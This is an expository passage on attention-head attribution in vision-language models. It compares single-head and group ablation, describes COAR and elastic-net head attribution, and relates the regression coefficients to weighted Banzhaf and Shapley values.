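Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) directly compared single heads with groups of heads in vision-language models in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. They gave the models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" The right answer to the "usually" question comes from stored knowledge and conflicts with the picture, and the models' accuracy on it ranged from 17.7% to 55.7%. The analysis used only the objects for which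 a model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 objects per model.

Lietzow and colleagues first looked for heads that help decide between the two answers. They ran each model on the same image with two different questions, took a head's output at the last position from one run, and inserted it into the other. They measured how far this moved the logit difference between the two colours towards its value in the run that supplied the output, where 0 means no movement and 1 means it reached that value. In each model, 2.5 to 4.8% of heads stood out, mostly in the second half of the network. The researchers call a head "promoting" if inserting its output moves the answer towards that of the run it came from, and "suppressing" if it moves the answer away.

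Next they set head outputs to zero at the last position, either one head at a time or all the promoting heads together, and counted how often the answer to the "usually" question flipped to the colour in the picture.

| Model | Promoting heads | Answers flipped by the whole group | Answers flipped by the leading single head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% |
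| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7% | 18.1% |

Ablating the suppressing heads as a group had much less effect, flipping between 0.5% and 19.2% of these answers. Ablating the promoting heads changed at most 7.5% of answers to the "here" question. The models therefore need the promoting heads to answer from memory when the picture contradicts it, but can mostly report what the picture shows without them.

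The gap between the effect of a group of heads and that of a single head varies widely across models. For 85.5% of the answers that the group flipped in Qwen-VL 7B, no single head could flip the answer alone. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head in layer 15 accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Testing one head at a time would therefore reveal most of the mechanism in PaliGemma 3B but very little of it in Qwen-VL 7B. In both model families with two sizes here, the larger model also depends less on its leading head, although two pairs are too few to establish a trend.

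Lietzow and colleagues describe the 85.5% as a measure of redundancy, but a count of flipped answers can't establish that. Suppose "red" leads "blue" by 5 logits, and ten heads each contribute 1 logit to that lead. Ablating any one leaves a lead of 4, so the model still answers "red". Ablating all ten puts "blue" ahead by 5. No single head can flip the answer, even though no head duplicates another and the model doesn't compensate for the ablated head. Their logit results are at least partly consistent with this explanation, because individual ablations still reduced the lead of the stored-knowledge answer by 0.2 to 1.7 points. A logit-based score, like that of Kim and colleagues, would have given those heads nonzero scores.

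The heads also do different jobs. Some late heads write the answer directly. When Lietzow and colleagues translated the change in these heads' output into vocabulary scores, the colour in the picture was among the top 20 words in over 80% of examples. This almost never happened for most of the other selected heads, although they also had strong effects on the answer. They seem to route information. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads on average put 0.19 to 0.24 more of their attention on the image for the "here" question than for the "usually" question. A routing head followed by a writing head resembles the toy model that needs both, so single-head scores could count part of the same effect twice, even in a model where they miss other effects.

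The result extends beyond colours. On a set of images with other oddities, such as a snowplow clearing sand, the same selection procedure found most of the promoting heads again, including all 12 in PaliGemma 10B. Ablating the heads selected from these images flipped 38.1 to 59.3% of the stored-knowledge answers, though only 17 to 33 images per model were usable.

How badly single-head scores fail therefore depends on the model and probably on the task. These heads help a model answer from memory despite the image, whereas Kim and colleagues study heads that bring the image's content to the answer. The interventions also differ, because zeroing a head's output removes its text content as well as its image content.

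One robustness check comes closer to the function that head attribution measures. Lietzow and colleagues kept the question fixed and switched between the original and recoloured images to pick out heads that respond to the colour in the picture. Ablating all the promoting heads found this way flipped 40.6% of the answers to the "here" question in Qwen-VL 3B, but only 9.0% in Qwen-VL 7B and 1.8% in PaliGemma 10B.

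## Estimating every head's contribution by regression

Lietzow and colleagues could ablate heads as a group because they had already chosen which heads to include. Without such a shortlist, there are too many groups to try, since 1,024 heads can be on or off in $2^{1024}$ patterns. Shah and colleagues treat this as a prediction problem and try to predict the model's output under all the patterns from a random sample of them.

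### Component attribution

The method starts with a trained model, one input and a division of the model into $N$ components. These could be whole attention layers, single attention heads, convolutional filters or even single parameters. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on that input under the on/off pattern $x$, which has one entry $x_i$ per component. Component attribution approximates this output with a sum:

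$$f(x) \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i$$

Each component has one fixed score $w_i$, which is added to the prediction only when the component is intact. The constant $b$ is the predicted output with every component ablated. With $b = 0.2$ and scores of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, the formula predicts 0.9 for the intact model and 0.6 if the second component is ablated.

The formula has no term for pairs of components, so it can't reproduce either of the two-head toy models, where the effect of one head depends on the other. Shah and colleagues concede that neural networks have many such interactions and that a sum isn't guaranteed to work, so they measure how accurate it is.

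Their algorithm, COAR (component attribution via regression), has two steps. The experimenter first ablates a random set of components, always the same fraction of the total, records the output, and repeats this with $m$ different sets. Then linear regression finds the constant and the scores that minimise the squared prediction error:

$$\min_{b,\,w} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \Big(b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i^{(k)} - f(x^{(k)})\Big)^2$$

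The procedure needs only ordinary runs of the model, with no gradients and no access to training data. It produces a separate set of scores for each input.

Shah and colleagues tested the method mainly on three image classifiers. Two of them, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, are convolutional networks, and their components are convolutional filters. The third, ViT-B/16, is an image transformer, and its components are single rows of its weight matrices. The researchers ablated a component by setting its weights to zero. They recorded the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the right class minus the highest logit of any wrong class.

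| Classifier | Training images | Components | Ablated per run | Runs per input | Runs per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | about 2,300 | 10% | 50,000 | 22 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 | 2.4 |

### How well the sums predict

To test the scores, Shah and colleagues ablated new random sets of filters and computed the correlation between the predicted and actual margins. The average correlation was 0.65 for ResNet-50 with 5% of the filters ablated, and 0.74 for ResNet-18 with 10% ablated. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, so the sums are useful but captured only about 42% of the variation in ResNet-50 and 55% in ResNet-18.

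They compared COAR with four ways of scoring components that need less compute. Leave-one-out ablates each component alone, as the single-head ablation score does, and predicts the effect of ablating a group by adding up the individual effects. A second method estimates the leave-one-out effect by multiplying the gradient of the output by the change in weights that ablation would cause. The other two, neuron conductance and internal influence, adapt integrated gradients, a technique that scores the parts of an input by accumulating gradients. Both had low correlations on all three classifiers. Leave-one-out had the highest correlation of the four on ResNet-50, at 0.34, about half of COAR's.

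COAR's advantage there doesn't come only from using more runs. It still did better when Shah and colleagues cut its runs from 100,000 to 20,000, fewer than the 22,720 that leave-one-out needs for ResNet-50 at one run per component. But the test favours COAR because it measures how well each method predicts the effect of ablating about 1,136 filters at once, which is what COAR's training runs measured. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a single filter from an otherwise intact model, and this comparison doesn't test how well either method estimates that effect.

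Head attribution works inside a language model, so the results for text models are closer to its setting. For GPT-2 on short children's stories, Shah and colleagues divided the model into 64,512 weight vectors and fitted scores to 200,000 runs per story, each with 2.5% of the vectors ablated. On new ablation patterns, the average correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.85. For Phi-2, they used yes/no questions about a passage and 55,552 components, each a block of ten weight vectors, and the correlation was 0.66. The quality of the fit evidently depends on the model and task, so an experimenter has to check it each time.

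Another of their experiments used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on chest X-rays and recorded the logit for an enlarged heart instead of a margin. Head attribution also records a plain logit. The correlation was 0.7 with 5% of the filters ablated, so the approach doesn't need a wrong answer to compare with.

They also tried a different ablation on ResNet-18, halving the activations of the selected filters instead of setting them to zero. The two procedures gave similar scores, and scores fitted to halving predicted the effects of zeroing. This is mild evidence that the choice of replacement doesn't determine the scores. But halving and zeroing both move an activation toward zero, so the result doesn't show much about whether zeros and averages over other photographs would give similar scores.

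### Scores as a guide to editing

Shah and colleagues wanted to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. They computed scores for a few target inputs, where they wanted a change, and a few reference inputs, where they didn't. For each component, they divided the difference between its average scores on the two sets by the standard error of that difference, as in a t-test. They then ablated the components with the most extreme values.

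Ablating eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters in this way lowered its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy almost unchanged. Another edit dealt with typographic attacks, in which adding a word such as "taxi" to a picture of a household object makes the classifier report a taxi. The classifier was built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. Ablating 300 of the classifier's 82,944 components raised its accuracy from 51% to 89% on synthetic attacks and from 54% to 86% on photographs of real ones, although the components' scores came only from synthetic attacks.

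These edits are a stronger test than the correlations in one respect, because they show that the scores remained useful well outside the conditions of the fit. The edits ablated at most 0.4% of the components, whereas the scores came from runs that ablated several per cent. But an edit needs only a few components with large, clear effects, so it doesn't check the scores of the thousands of others.

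### What changes for attention heads

Kim and colleagues keep the regression and replace most of what surrounds it:

| | COAR on the three classifiers | Head attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Convolutional filter, or row of a weight matrix | One attention head's access to the image |
| Ablation | Set its weights to zero | Replace its image keys and values with averages |
| Share ablated per run | 5 or 10% | 75% |
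| Recorded output | Correct-class margin | Normalised logit, π(x) |
| Runs per input | 50,000 to 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Regression | Least squares | Least squares with an elastic net penalty |
| Purpose | Predict ablations and edit the model | Explain which heads carry the image's content |

Head attribution can probably ablate so many heads because it only cuts them off from the image, which is a much narrower intervention than zeroing weights. The ablated heads still process text, so the language model stays largely functional. Shah and colleagues warn that ablating too many components can damage a model until it no longer represents the original. They chose what fraction to ablate by checking how far accuracy fell and how closely the ablated model's outputs tracked the intact model's. With 15% of components ablated, the ResNets had lost much of their accuracy, but the vision transformer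 had not. The share of heads ablated also affects what the scores measure, and Kim and colleagues tested several values.

### The procedure for one photograph

For a photograph that the model answers correctly, and with the averaged keys and values already stored, the procedure is:

1. Run the model with every head intact and again with every head ablated. These two runs fix 1 and 0 on the scale of π(x).
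2. Number the heads in order, so that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ becomes number $n = \ell H + h$, where $H$ is the number of heads per layer and all counting starts at 0.
3. Draw a random pattern $x$ in which 75% of the entries are 0.
4. Run the model once over the prompt with those heads ablated, read the answer's logit at the last position and convert it to π(x).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 10,000 patterns, each with its π(x).
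6. Set aside 2,000 of the patterns at random and fit a linear formula to the other 8,000.
7. Use the formula to predict π(x) for the 2,000 patterns that the fit didn't use, and compare the predictions with the measurements.

The formula in step 6 is

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_{n} \theta_n x_n$$

The attribution coefficient $\theta_n$ is the score of head $n$ for this photograph. A second photograph needs its own 10,000 runs and gets its own coefficients.

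LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so head 5 in layer 20 is number 645. Each run ablates 768 heads and leaves 256 intact. Over the 8,000 training runs, each head is intact about 2,000 times and ablated about 6,000 times.

The training runs also include every combination of any two heads. Both are intact in about 500 runs, exactly one is intact in about 3,000, and both are ablated in about 4,500. Single-head ablation can't detect when either head is enough on its own for the model's answer. With these runs, the experimenter can compare the thousands where both heads are missing with the thousands where one is present, and the difference shows up in both heads' coefficients.

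### The elastic net penalty

Least squares alone will fit some chance patterns when it has 1,024 coefficients to adjust. Kim and colleagues therefore use elastic net regularisation, which adds a cost for large coefficients. They rely on the Python library scikit-learn. In the notation used here, scikit-learn's *ElasticNet* minimises

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big(\pi(x^{(k)}) - \hat{\pi}(x^{(k)})\Big)^2 + \lambda r \sum_n |\theta_n| + \frac{\lambda(1-r)}{2}\sum_n \theta_n^2$$

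where $m$ is the number of training runs. The setting $\lambda$ controls the overall strength of the penalty, and $r$, between 0 and 1, divides it between the two parts. (The library's own names for them are alpha and l1_ratio.) The part with absolute values, called the L1 penalty, can push small coefficients all the way to zero. The part with squares, the L2 penalty, shrinks large coefficients more than small ones but rarely makes any of them exactly zero.

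Random patterns make the heads nearly uncorrelated with one another, which allows a simple approximation for each head separately. If least squares alone would give a head the positive coefficient $\hat\theta$, elastic net gives it roughly

$$\theta = \frac{\max(v\hat\theta - \lambda r,\; 0)}{v + \lambda(1-r)}$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the head's on/off setting, which is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. For example, with $\lambda = 0.001$ and $r = 0.5$, a coefficient of 0.05 shrinks to about 0.047, and a coefficient of 0.002 becomes exactly 0.

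These settings have to suit the scale of π(x). With scikit-learn's defaults, $\lambda = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, a head would get a nonzero coefficient only if its least-squares coefficient were above 2.67. No head can reach that if π(x) stays between 0 and 1, so the regression would return zero for every head and predict the same value for every pattern.

A weaker penalty can still remove real contributions. If the transfer were spread evenly over all 1,024 heads, each head's share would be just under 0.001, and the penalty in the illustration would set every coefficient to 0. A coefficient of 0 therefore means that the head's estimated effect was too small to outweigh the penalty, and the head may still contribute a little.

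If every run ablates exactly 768 of the 1,024 heads, the entries of $x$ always add up to 256. Adding 0.01 to every coefficient and subtracting 2.56 from $b$ then leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data can determine only the differences between the coefficients, not their overall level. The penalty sets that level, because it applies to the coefficients and not to $b$. Its L2 part is smallest at the level where the coefficients average zero, and its L1 part is smallest where their median is zero. A median of zero is sensible if most heads do almost nothing.

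The ranking of the heads doesn't depend on the level, but a statement such as "this head contributes 0.1" does. An experimenter can avoid the problem by ablating each head independently with 75% probability. The number of ablated heads then varies from run to run, usually by about 14 either way, which gives the regression some information about the level.

### How well the formula fits

Kim and colleagues report two measures of fit on the held-out patterns. The first is $R^2$, which scikit-learn defines as 1 minus the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of the measured values' squared deviations from their mean. If three measured values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the predictions are 0.25, 0.4 and 0.55, the two sums are 0.005 and 0.08, so $R^2$ is about 0.94. Always predicting the mean gives 0, and worse predictions give a negative value. The second is the Pearson correlation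 $\rho$, which is unaffected by errors in the overall level or scale of the predictions.

| Model | $R^2$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.89 ± 0.03 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.83 ± 0.05 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 0.91 ± 0.02 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 0.92 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.79 ± 0.05 | 0.89 ± 0.03 |
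| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.89 ± 0.03 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.88 ± 0.03 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |

A formula with no interaction terms thus accounts for 77 to 92% of the variation in π(x). The correlations are higher than those for COAR. Extra data doesn't explain this, because head attribution used about 8 training runs per head in LLaVA-1.5-7B, while COAR used 22 per filter in ResNet-18 and reached a correlation of only 0.74. The reason could be the milder ablation, the coarser components or the simple task, but the two studies don't show which.

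In each family, the regression fits the smallest model best. Larger models generally have more heads to estimate from the same number of runs, which would lower the fit somewhat. That seems unlikely to explain the InternVL2.5 results, where $R^2$ drops sharply between the 1B and 2B models and then hardly changes up to 8B.

$R^2$ is also almost exactly $\rho^2$ in every row. It can't exceed $\rho^2$, and it is smaller when the predictions are systematically too high, too low, too spread out or too compressed. The elastic net penalty evidently hasn't distorted the predictions much overall. But this check isn't sensitive to mild shrinkage, because compressing all the predictions by 10% would reduce $R^2$ by only 1% of its value.

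The unexplained 18% in LLaVA-1.5-7B must come from interactions between heads or from having too few runs to estimate the coefficients precisely. Measurement noise can't explain it, because running the same pattern twice gives the same logit apart from rounding. By a standard approximation, fitting $p$ coefficients by least squares to $m$ runs raises the error on new patterns by a factor of about $m/(m-p)$, which here is $8000/6976$, or 1.15. With unlimited runs, the unexplained share would fall from 18% to about 16%, so most of it reflects interactions that no sum of fixed scores can represent.

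A high $R^2$ for the whole formula doesn't mean that every coefficient is precise. Suppose π(x) varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15 (an invented but plausible figure). The typical prediction error is then about 0.064, and the standard error of one head's coefficient is roughly

$$\frac{0.064}{\sqrt{8000 \times 0.1875}} \approx 0.0016$$

A coefficient of 0.05 is clearly different from zero, but a single photograph isn't enough to tell a coefficient of 0.001 from one of 0.002. The order of the many heads near the bottom of the ranking is therefore mostly chance.

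The held-out patterns, like the training patterns, have 75% of the heads ablated, so the fit in the table applies to models with about a quarter of their heads connected to the image. Shah and colleagues measured how quickly accuracy declines as the fraction ablated moves away from the one used for fitting. For ResNet-18, scores fitted with 10% ablated had a correlation of 0.74 at that fraction, 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. When they fitted ResNet-50 once with 5% ablated and once with 10%, each set of scores did better at fractions near its own. These declines are gentle, but the changes in fraction are also small. Going from 75% ablated to a fully intact model is a much larger change, and an $R^2$ measured at 75% doesn't show how well the fit holds for the intact model.

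### Computing cost

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kim and colleagues report about 0.81 GPU hours per photograph on a single NVIDIA RTX 6000, or about 160 GPU hours for the 200 photographs in the main experiment. If the 10,000 runs account for all that time, each takes about 0.29 seconds. At that rate, scoring every head by single-head ablation would take about five minutes per photograph instead of 49.

This is practical for one model and one question, but every comparison adds to the compute required. Testing nine rewordings of the prompt, each on 40 photographs, requires 360 more regressions, or roughly 290 GPU hours at the same rate. Kim and colleagues say they ran one of their analyses on only selected models because of the compute required, and they list more efficient methods as future work.

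The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer runs. Shah and colleagues found that using a fifth as many runs lowered the correlation for ResNet-18 only from 0.70 to 0.65. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the approximation above suggests that using 4,000 training runs instead of 8,000 would reduce $R^2$ from 0.82 to about 0.79. With 2,000 runs it would fall to about 0.68, although the elastic net penalty should make this drop smaller. Fewer runs would be enough to find the heads with the largest coefficients, but the smaller coefficients would be less reliable.

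Because the ablation leaves the 576 image positions unchanged, an implementer can compute the image keys and values once, store them, and then process only the text tokens in each run. The prompt has only about 20 text tokens, so this should remove most of the computation without changing any result. Several patterns can also run in one batch, because they share the same photograph and prompt.

Reducing the computation further requires a different estimator. Shah and colleagues chose their random subsets for simplicity and suggest that choosing them more carefully could give the same accuracy with fewer runs. They also propose replacing the linear formula with decision trees or kernel methods, which can represent interactions. That could recover some of the variation that a sum misses, but it would give up the single fixed score per head that makes the linear version easy to read. Gradients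 would take far less computation than either, since one backward pass gives an estimate for every component. In the ResNet-50 comparison, however, gradient-based scores predicted group ablations less well than leave-one-out did, and leave-one-out was itself much less accurate than the regression.

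## What a coefficient means

Kim and colleagues read the attribution coefficient θ as a head's contribution to the final logit. The regression guarantees only that the coefficients are the weights that best predict π(x) in a sample of partly ablated models, so a head's weight depends on which models are in the sample. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues work out what the weight equals in their papers. The calculations for attention heads below therefore come from neither paper, but they apply theorems that game theorists had already proved for other purposes.

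### The average effect of reconnecting a head

Suppose the experimenter decides separately for each head, connecting it to the image with probability $q$ and ablating it otherwise. An ablation ratio of 75% corresponds to $q = 0.25$. Suppose also that there are enough runs for chance not to matter, and that the regression has no penalty. Because the heads' settings are independent of one another, the least-squares coefficient of head $n$ is simply

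$$\theta_n = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_n, \pi)}{\text{Var}(x_n)}, \qquad \text{Var}(x_n) = q(1-q)$$

Write $\bar\pi_1$ for the average of π over the runs with head $n$ on, and $\bar\pi_0$ for the average over the runs with it off. The overall average is $q\bar\pi_1 + (1-q)\bar\pi_0$, so the covariance is

$$q\bar\pi_1 - q\big(q\bar\pi_1 + (1-q)\bar\pi_0\big) = q(1-q)(\bar\pi_1 - \bar\pi_0)$$

Dividing by the variance leaves

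$$\theta_n = \bar\pi_1 - \bar\pi_0$$

The other heads are on equally often whether head $n$ is on or off, so the coefficient is the effect of reconnecting head $n$ alone, averaged over random states of the others. The elastic net penalty then shrinks this average somewhat.

In the dog photograph, where access to the image is worth 12 logits, a coefficient of 0.1 means that reconnecting the head raises the logit of "dog" by 1.2 on average. That average is over models in which about three quarters of the other heads are cut off from the photograph, and it can hide very different behaviour. Each of these invented heads has a coefficient of 0.1:

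| How the head works | Effect of reconnecting it | Coefficient at $q = 0.25$ | Single-head ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the others | Always 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only together with a partner | 0.4 if the partner is on, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| As one of two substitutes | 0.133 if the other is off, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The regression alone doesn't distinguish these heads, but you can tell them apart by comparing each head's coefficient with its single-head score in the last column. If the score is well above the coefficient, the head probably depends on others. If it is well below, other heads can probably replace it. Computing the single-head scores as well would add only about a tenth to the number of runs.

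### How the ablation ratio changes the coefficients

In the toy model where either head suffices, reconnecting A raises π by 1 when B is off and doesn't change it when B is on. B is off with probability $1-q$, so A's coefficient is $1-q$. In the model that needs both heads, reconnecting A raises π by 1 only when B is on, so A's coefficient is $q$.

| $q$ | Ablation ratio | Either head suffices | Both heads needed |
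|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | near 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| near 1 | near 0% | 0 | 1 |

As $q$ approaches 1, the coefficients approach the single-head scores, because almost every other head is then intact. At the ratio that Kim and colleagues use, two heads that duplicate each other each get three times the coefficient of two heads that work only together, even though each pair accounts for the whole answer.

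Kim and colleagues say that ablating heads in groups mitigates the interactions between them. This is largely right for heads that can substitute for each other, because a head's substitute is usually ablated too and so seldom masks the head's effect. But group ablation makes the problem worse for heads that work together, because a head's partner is usually ablated when the head is active.

The number of heads in the group matters as well. If any one of $m$ heads suffices, a head's coefficient is $(1-q)^{m-1}$, the probability that all its substitutes are off. If the model needs all $m$, the coefficient is $q^{m-1}$. At $q = 0.25$ this gives:

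| Heads in the group | Each coefficient, any one suffices | Each coefficient, all needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.000004 |
| 20 | 0.004 | practically 0 |

The heads in a strict chain of five would have coefficients near zero. So would 20 interchangeable heads, because about five of them stay on in a typical run and turning on another changes nothing. Real heads are unlikely to depend on or replace each other so completely, and partial dependence would make the effect weaker. Still, a low coefficient at the 75% ratio is weak evidence that a head is unimportant. Kim and colleagues' experiment with other ratios can show whether the ranking of heads holds up, but no such experiment can determine how much credit a substitute deserves compared with a partner.

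The coefficients also can't distinguish a redundant head from a backup that is inactive in the normal run. Suppose head A normally writes "dog", and head B writes it only when A is off. Then π is 1 when at least one head is on and 0 when both are off, exactly as it would be if each head wrote "dog" whenever it was on. The regression therefore gives each head 0.75 in both cases, although the backup adds nothing in the normal run. Finding out what a head does in the normal run also requires a measurement from inside the model, such as the head's direct effect.

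### Why the fit need not hold for the intact model

The regression's constant $b$ makes the average prediction equal the average of π. In the toy models at $q = 0.25$, it is 0.0625 where either head suffices and −0.0625 where the model needs both. The fitted lines then predict:

| Heads on | Share of runs | Either suffices: true π | Predicted | Both needed: true π | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
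| Neither | 56.25% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | −0.0625 |
| One | 37.5% | 1 | 0.8125 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Both | 6.25% | 1 | 1.5625 | 1 | 0.4375 |

The true value for the intact model is 1 in both cases, but the line predicts 1.5625 when either head suffices and 0.4375 when both are needed. The fit can be this far off because the intact model makes up only a sixteenth of the runs. The line for the either-suffices model has an $R^2$ of 0.86, slightly better than the average of 0.82 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, yet it overshoots the intact model's value by more than half. For the model that needs both heads, $R^2$ is 0.40.

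With 1,024 heads, the intact model isn't in the sample at all. The number of connected heads is about 256, give or take 14, so a model with all 1,024 connected is some 55 standard deviations away. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, give an exact expansion that makes it possible to calculate what goes wrong. In the notation used here it begins

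$$\pi(x) = \bar\pi + \sum_n \theta_n (x_n - q) + \sum_{n<m} I_{nm}(x_n - q)(x_m - q) + \dots$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average of π, and $I_{nm}$ is the average interaction between heads $n$ and $m$. The linear fit keeps only $\bar\pi$ and the first sum. In random runs, the products in the second sum vary in sign and mostly cancel. For the intact model, every product equals $0.75^2 = 0.5625$, so interactions of the same sign add up.

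A nearly perfect $R^2$ at 75% is compatible with a large error at 0%. Suppose each of the 523,776 pairs had an interaction of one millionth. In the random runs, their combined effect would typically be around 0.0001, too small to lower $R^2$ noticeably. For the intact model, they would add about 0.29 to π, and the linear formula would miss all of it.

For the same reason, a coefficient of 0.1 doesn't mean that the head supplies 10% of the answer. The coefficients add up to 1.5 in one toy model and 0.5 in the other, and the method doesn't require them to add up to 1. By the definition of π, the true value is 0 with every head ablated and 1 with none ablated. Experimenters can therefore test how much this matters, without new runs, by comparing $b$ with 0 and $b + \sum_n \theta_n$ with 1. A poor match would show that the individual coefficients don't suit the intact model, but a good match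 wouldn't prove that they do, because errors from substitutes and partners can offset each other. Kim and colleagues report neither $b$ nor $b + \sum_n \theta_n$.

### If every run ablates the same number of heads

Comparing $b + \sum_n \theta_n$ with 1 works only if the number of ablated heads varies between runs. If every run ablates 768 heads, the penalty, not the data, determines the coefficients' shared level. Raising every coefficient by $c$ and adjusting $b$ to compensate doesn't affect the fit to the sampled patterns, but it moves the prediction for the intact model by $768c$.

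Shah and colleagues specify that all their random subsets are the same size. Kim and colleagues write only that they ablate 75% of the heads each time, which could mean that they ablate exactly 75% of them or that they ablate each head independently with probability 0.75.

The differences between coefficients keep a clear meaning in both designs:

$$\theta_i - \theta_j = \bar\pi(i \text{ on}, j \text{ off}) - \bar\pi(i \text{ off}, j \text{ on})$$

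This is the average change in π from swapping head $j$ for head $i$. A swap doesn't change the number of connected heads, so the comparison is still possible when that number is fixed. In the toy models, however, we could learn nothing else if every run connected exactly one head. π would always be 1 where either head suffices and always 0 where the model needs both. In each case the coefficients of A and B would be equal, and with the penalty they would all be 0.

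For a large model, the ambiguity affects totals much more than the coefficients of top-ranked heads. Suppose the average of π is 0.4 with exactly 256 heads on. If an experimenter chose the shared constant so that $b = 0$, the true value with all heads off, the coefficients would total 1.6. If the experimenter instead chose it so that the line reaches 1 for the intact model, the total would be 0.8. Each head's coefficient would differ by less than 0.001 between the two choices. The choice therefore barely affects a coefficient of 0.05 but substantially changes the combined contribution of several hundred heads.

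### Banzhaf values

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide the benefit of joint work among those who did it. A game assigns a number, called a worth, to every possible set of players, or coalition. Here the players are heads, a coalition is the set of heads that are on, and its worth is π.

The Banzhaf index, from the study of voting, scores a committee member by the probability that the member turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining, when every coalition of the other members is equally likely. Like the regression coefficient, the index is an average marginal effect, here with $q = 0.5$.

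Hammer and Holzman (1992), in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*, approximated functions of $n$ on/off variables by the linear function with the smallest total squared error over all $2^n$ patterns. They proved that this is the only linear function with the same average value as the original and the same average effect of switching on each variable. For a voting game, its coefficients are the Banzhaf indices.

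Building on a solution by Ding and colleagues, Marichal and Mathonet treat the case where players join independently, with probabilities that need not be one half. The coefficients in this case are weighted Banzhaf indices, which average each player's marginal effect over coalitions drawn with the chosen probabilities. With independent ablation and no penalty, head attribution estimates the weighted Banzhaf index at a probability of 0.25.

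This connection guarantees some properties of exact coefficients. A head that never changes π has a coefficient of 0, and a head that never lowers π can't have a negative one. If adding head $i$ to a set always gives at least as high a π as adding head $j$ to the same set, then $i$ ranks at least as high as $j$. Hammer and Holzman prove this last property for $q = 0.5$, and the swap formula extends it to any other value of $q$ that the heads share.

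The converses are false. In a five-variable example from Hammer and Holzman, switching on the fifth variable lowers the output by 1 if the first is on, raises it by 4 if the third is on, and lowers it by 6 if the second and fourth are both on. Its coefficient in the best linear fit is still exactly 0, because these effects cancel on average when $q = 0.5$. In general, the fifth variable's average effect is $3q - 6q^2$, which is 0.375 at $q = 0.25$ and −3 when all the other variables are on. So the ablation ratio can affect the sign of a coefficient as well as its size.

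### Shapley values

Banzhaf values needn't add up to the worth of the full coalition, which is a problem if the goal is to divide that total. Hammer and Holzman consider requiring the linear fit to match the true values for the empty and full coalitions. This shifts every coefficient by the same amount, including those of variables that do nothing. If the either-suffices model had eight idle heads besides A and B, the shift at $q = 0.25$ would lower A and B from 0.75 to 0.70 and give each idle head −0.05.

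The better-known Shapley value also averages a player's marginal effects, but over a different distribution of coalitions. Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, explain that the Banzhaf value treats all coalitions as equally likely, while the Shapley value treats all coalition sizes as equally likely and divides that probability equally among the coalitions of each size. With 1,024 heads, almost every coalition has close to 512 members, so the Banzhaf value reflects models with about half their heads on. Head attribution at 75% reflects models with about 256 on. The Shapley value gives a head's effect the same weight whether no other heads are on, all 1,023 are, or any number in between.

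Shapley values always add up to the difference between the endpoints, which is 1 for π, so a value of 0.1 would be a tenth of the total. In both toy models, each head gets 0.5, and in a group of $m$ heads that are all interchangeable or all necessary, each gets $1/m$. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it hides whether heads are substitutes or partners, which a researcher studying the mechanism would want to know.

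An experimenter could estimate Shapley values with head attribution. Marichal and Mathonet show that the Shapley value is the average of the weighted Banzhaf indices over all values of $q$ from 0 to 1. Running head attribution at several ablation ratios and averaging the coefficients would approximate it, provided the number of ablated heads varies enough to determine the coefficients' overall level. Five ratios would take about 4 GPU hours per photograph for LLaVA-1.5-7B, instead of 0.81 for one. The ratios would have to include values near 0 and 1, because a head with many substitutes has a visible effect only when almost all other heads are ablated.

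Ghorbani and Zou's *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applied Shapley values to the parts of a neural network. Shah and colleagues cite it among earlier measures of component importance.

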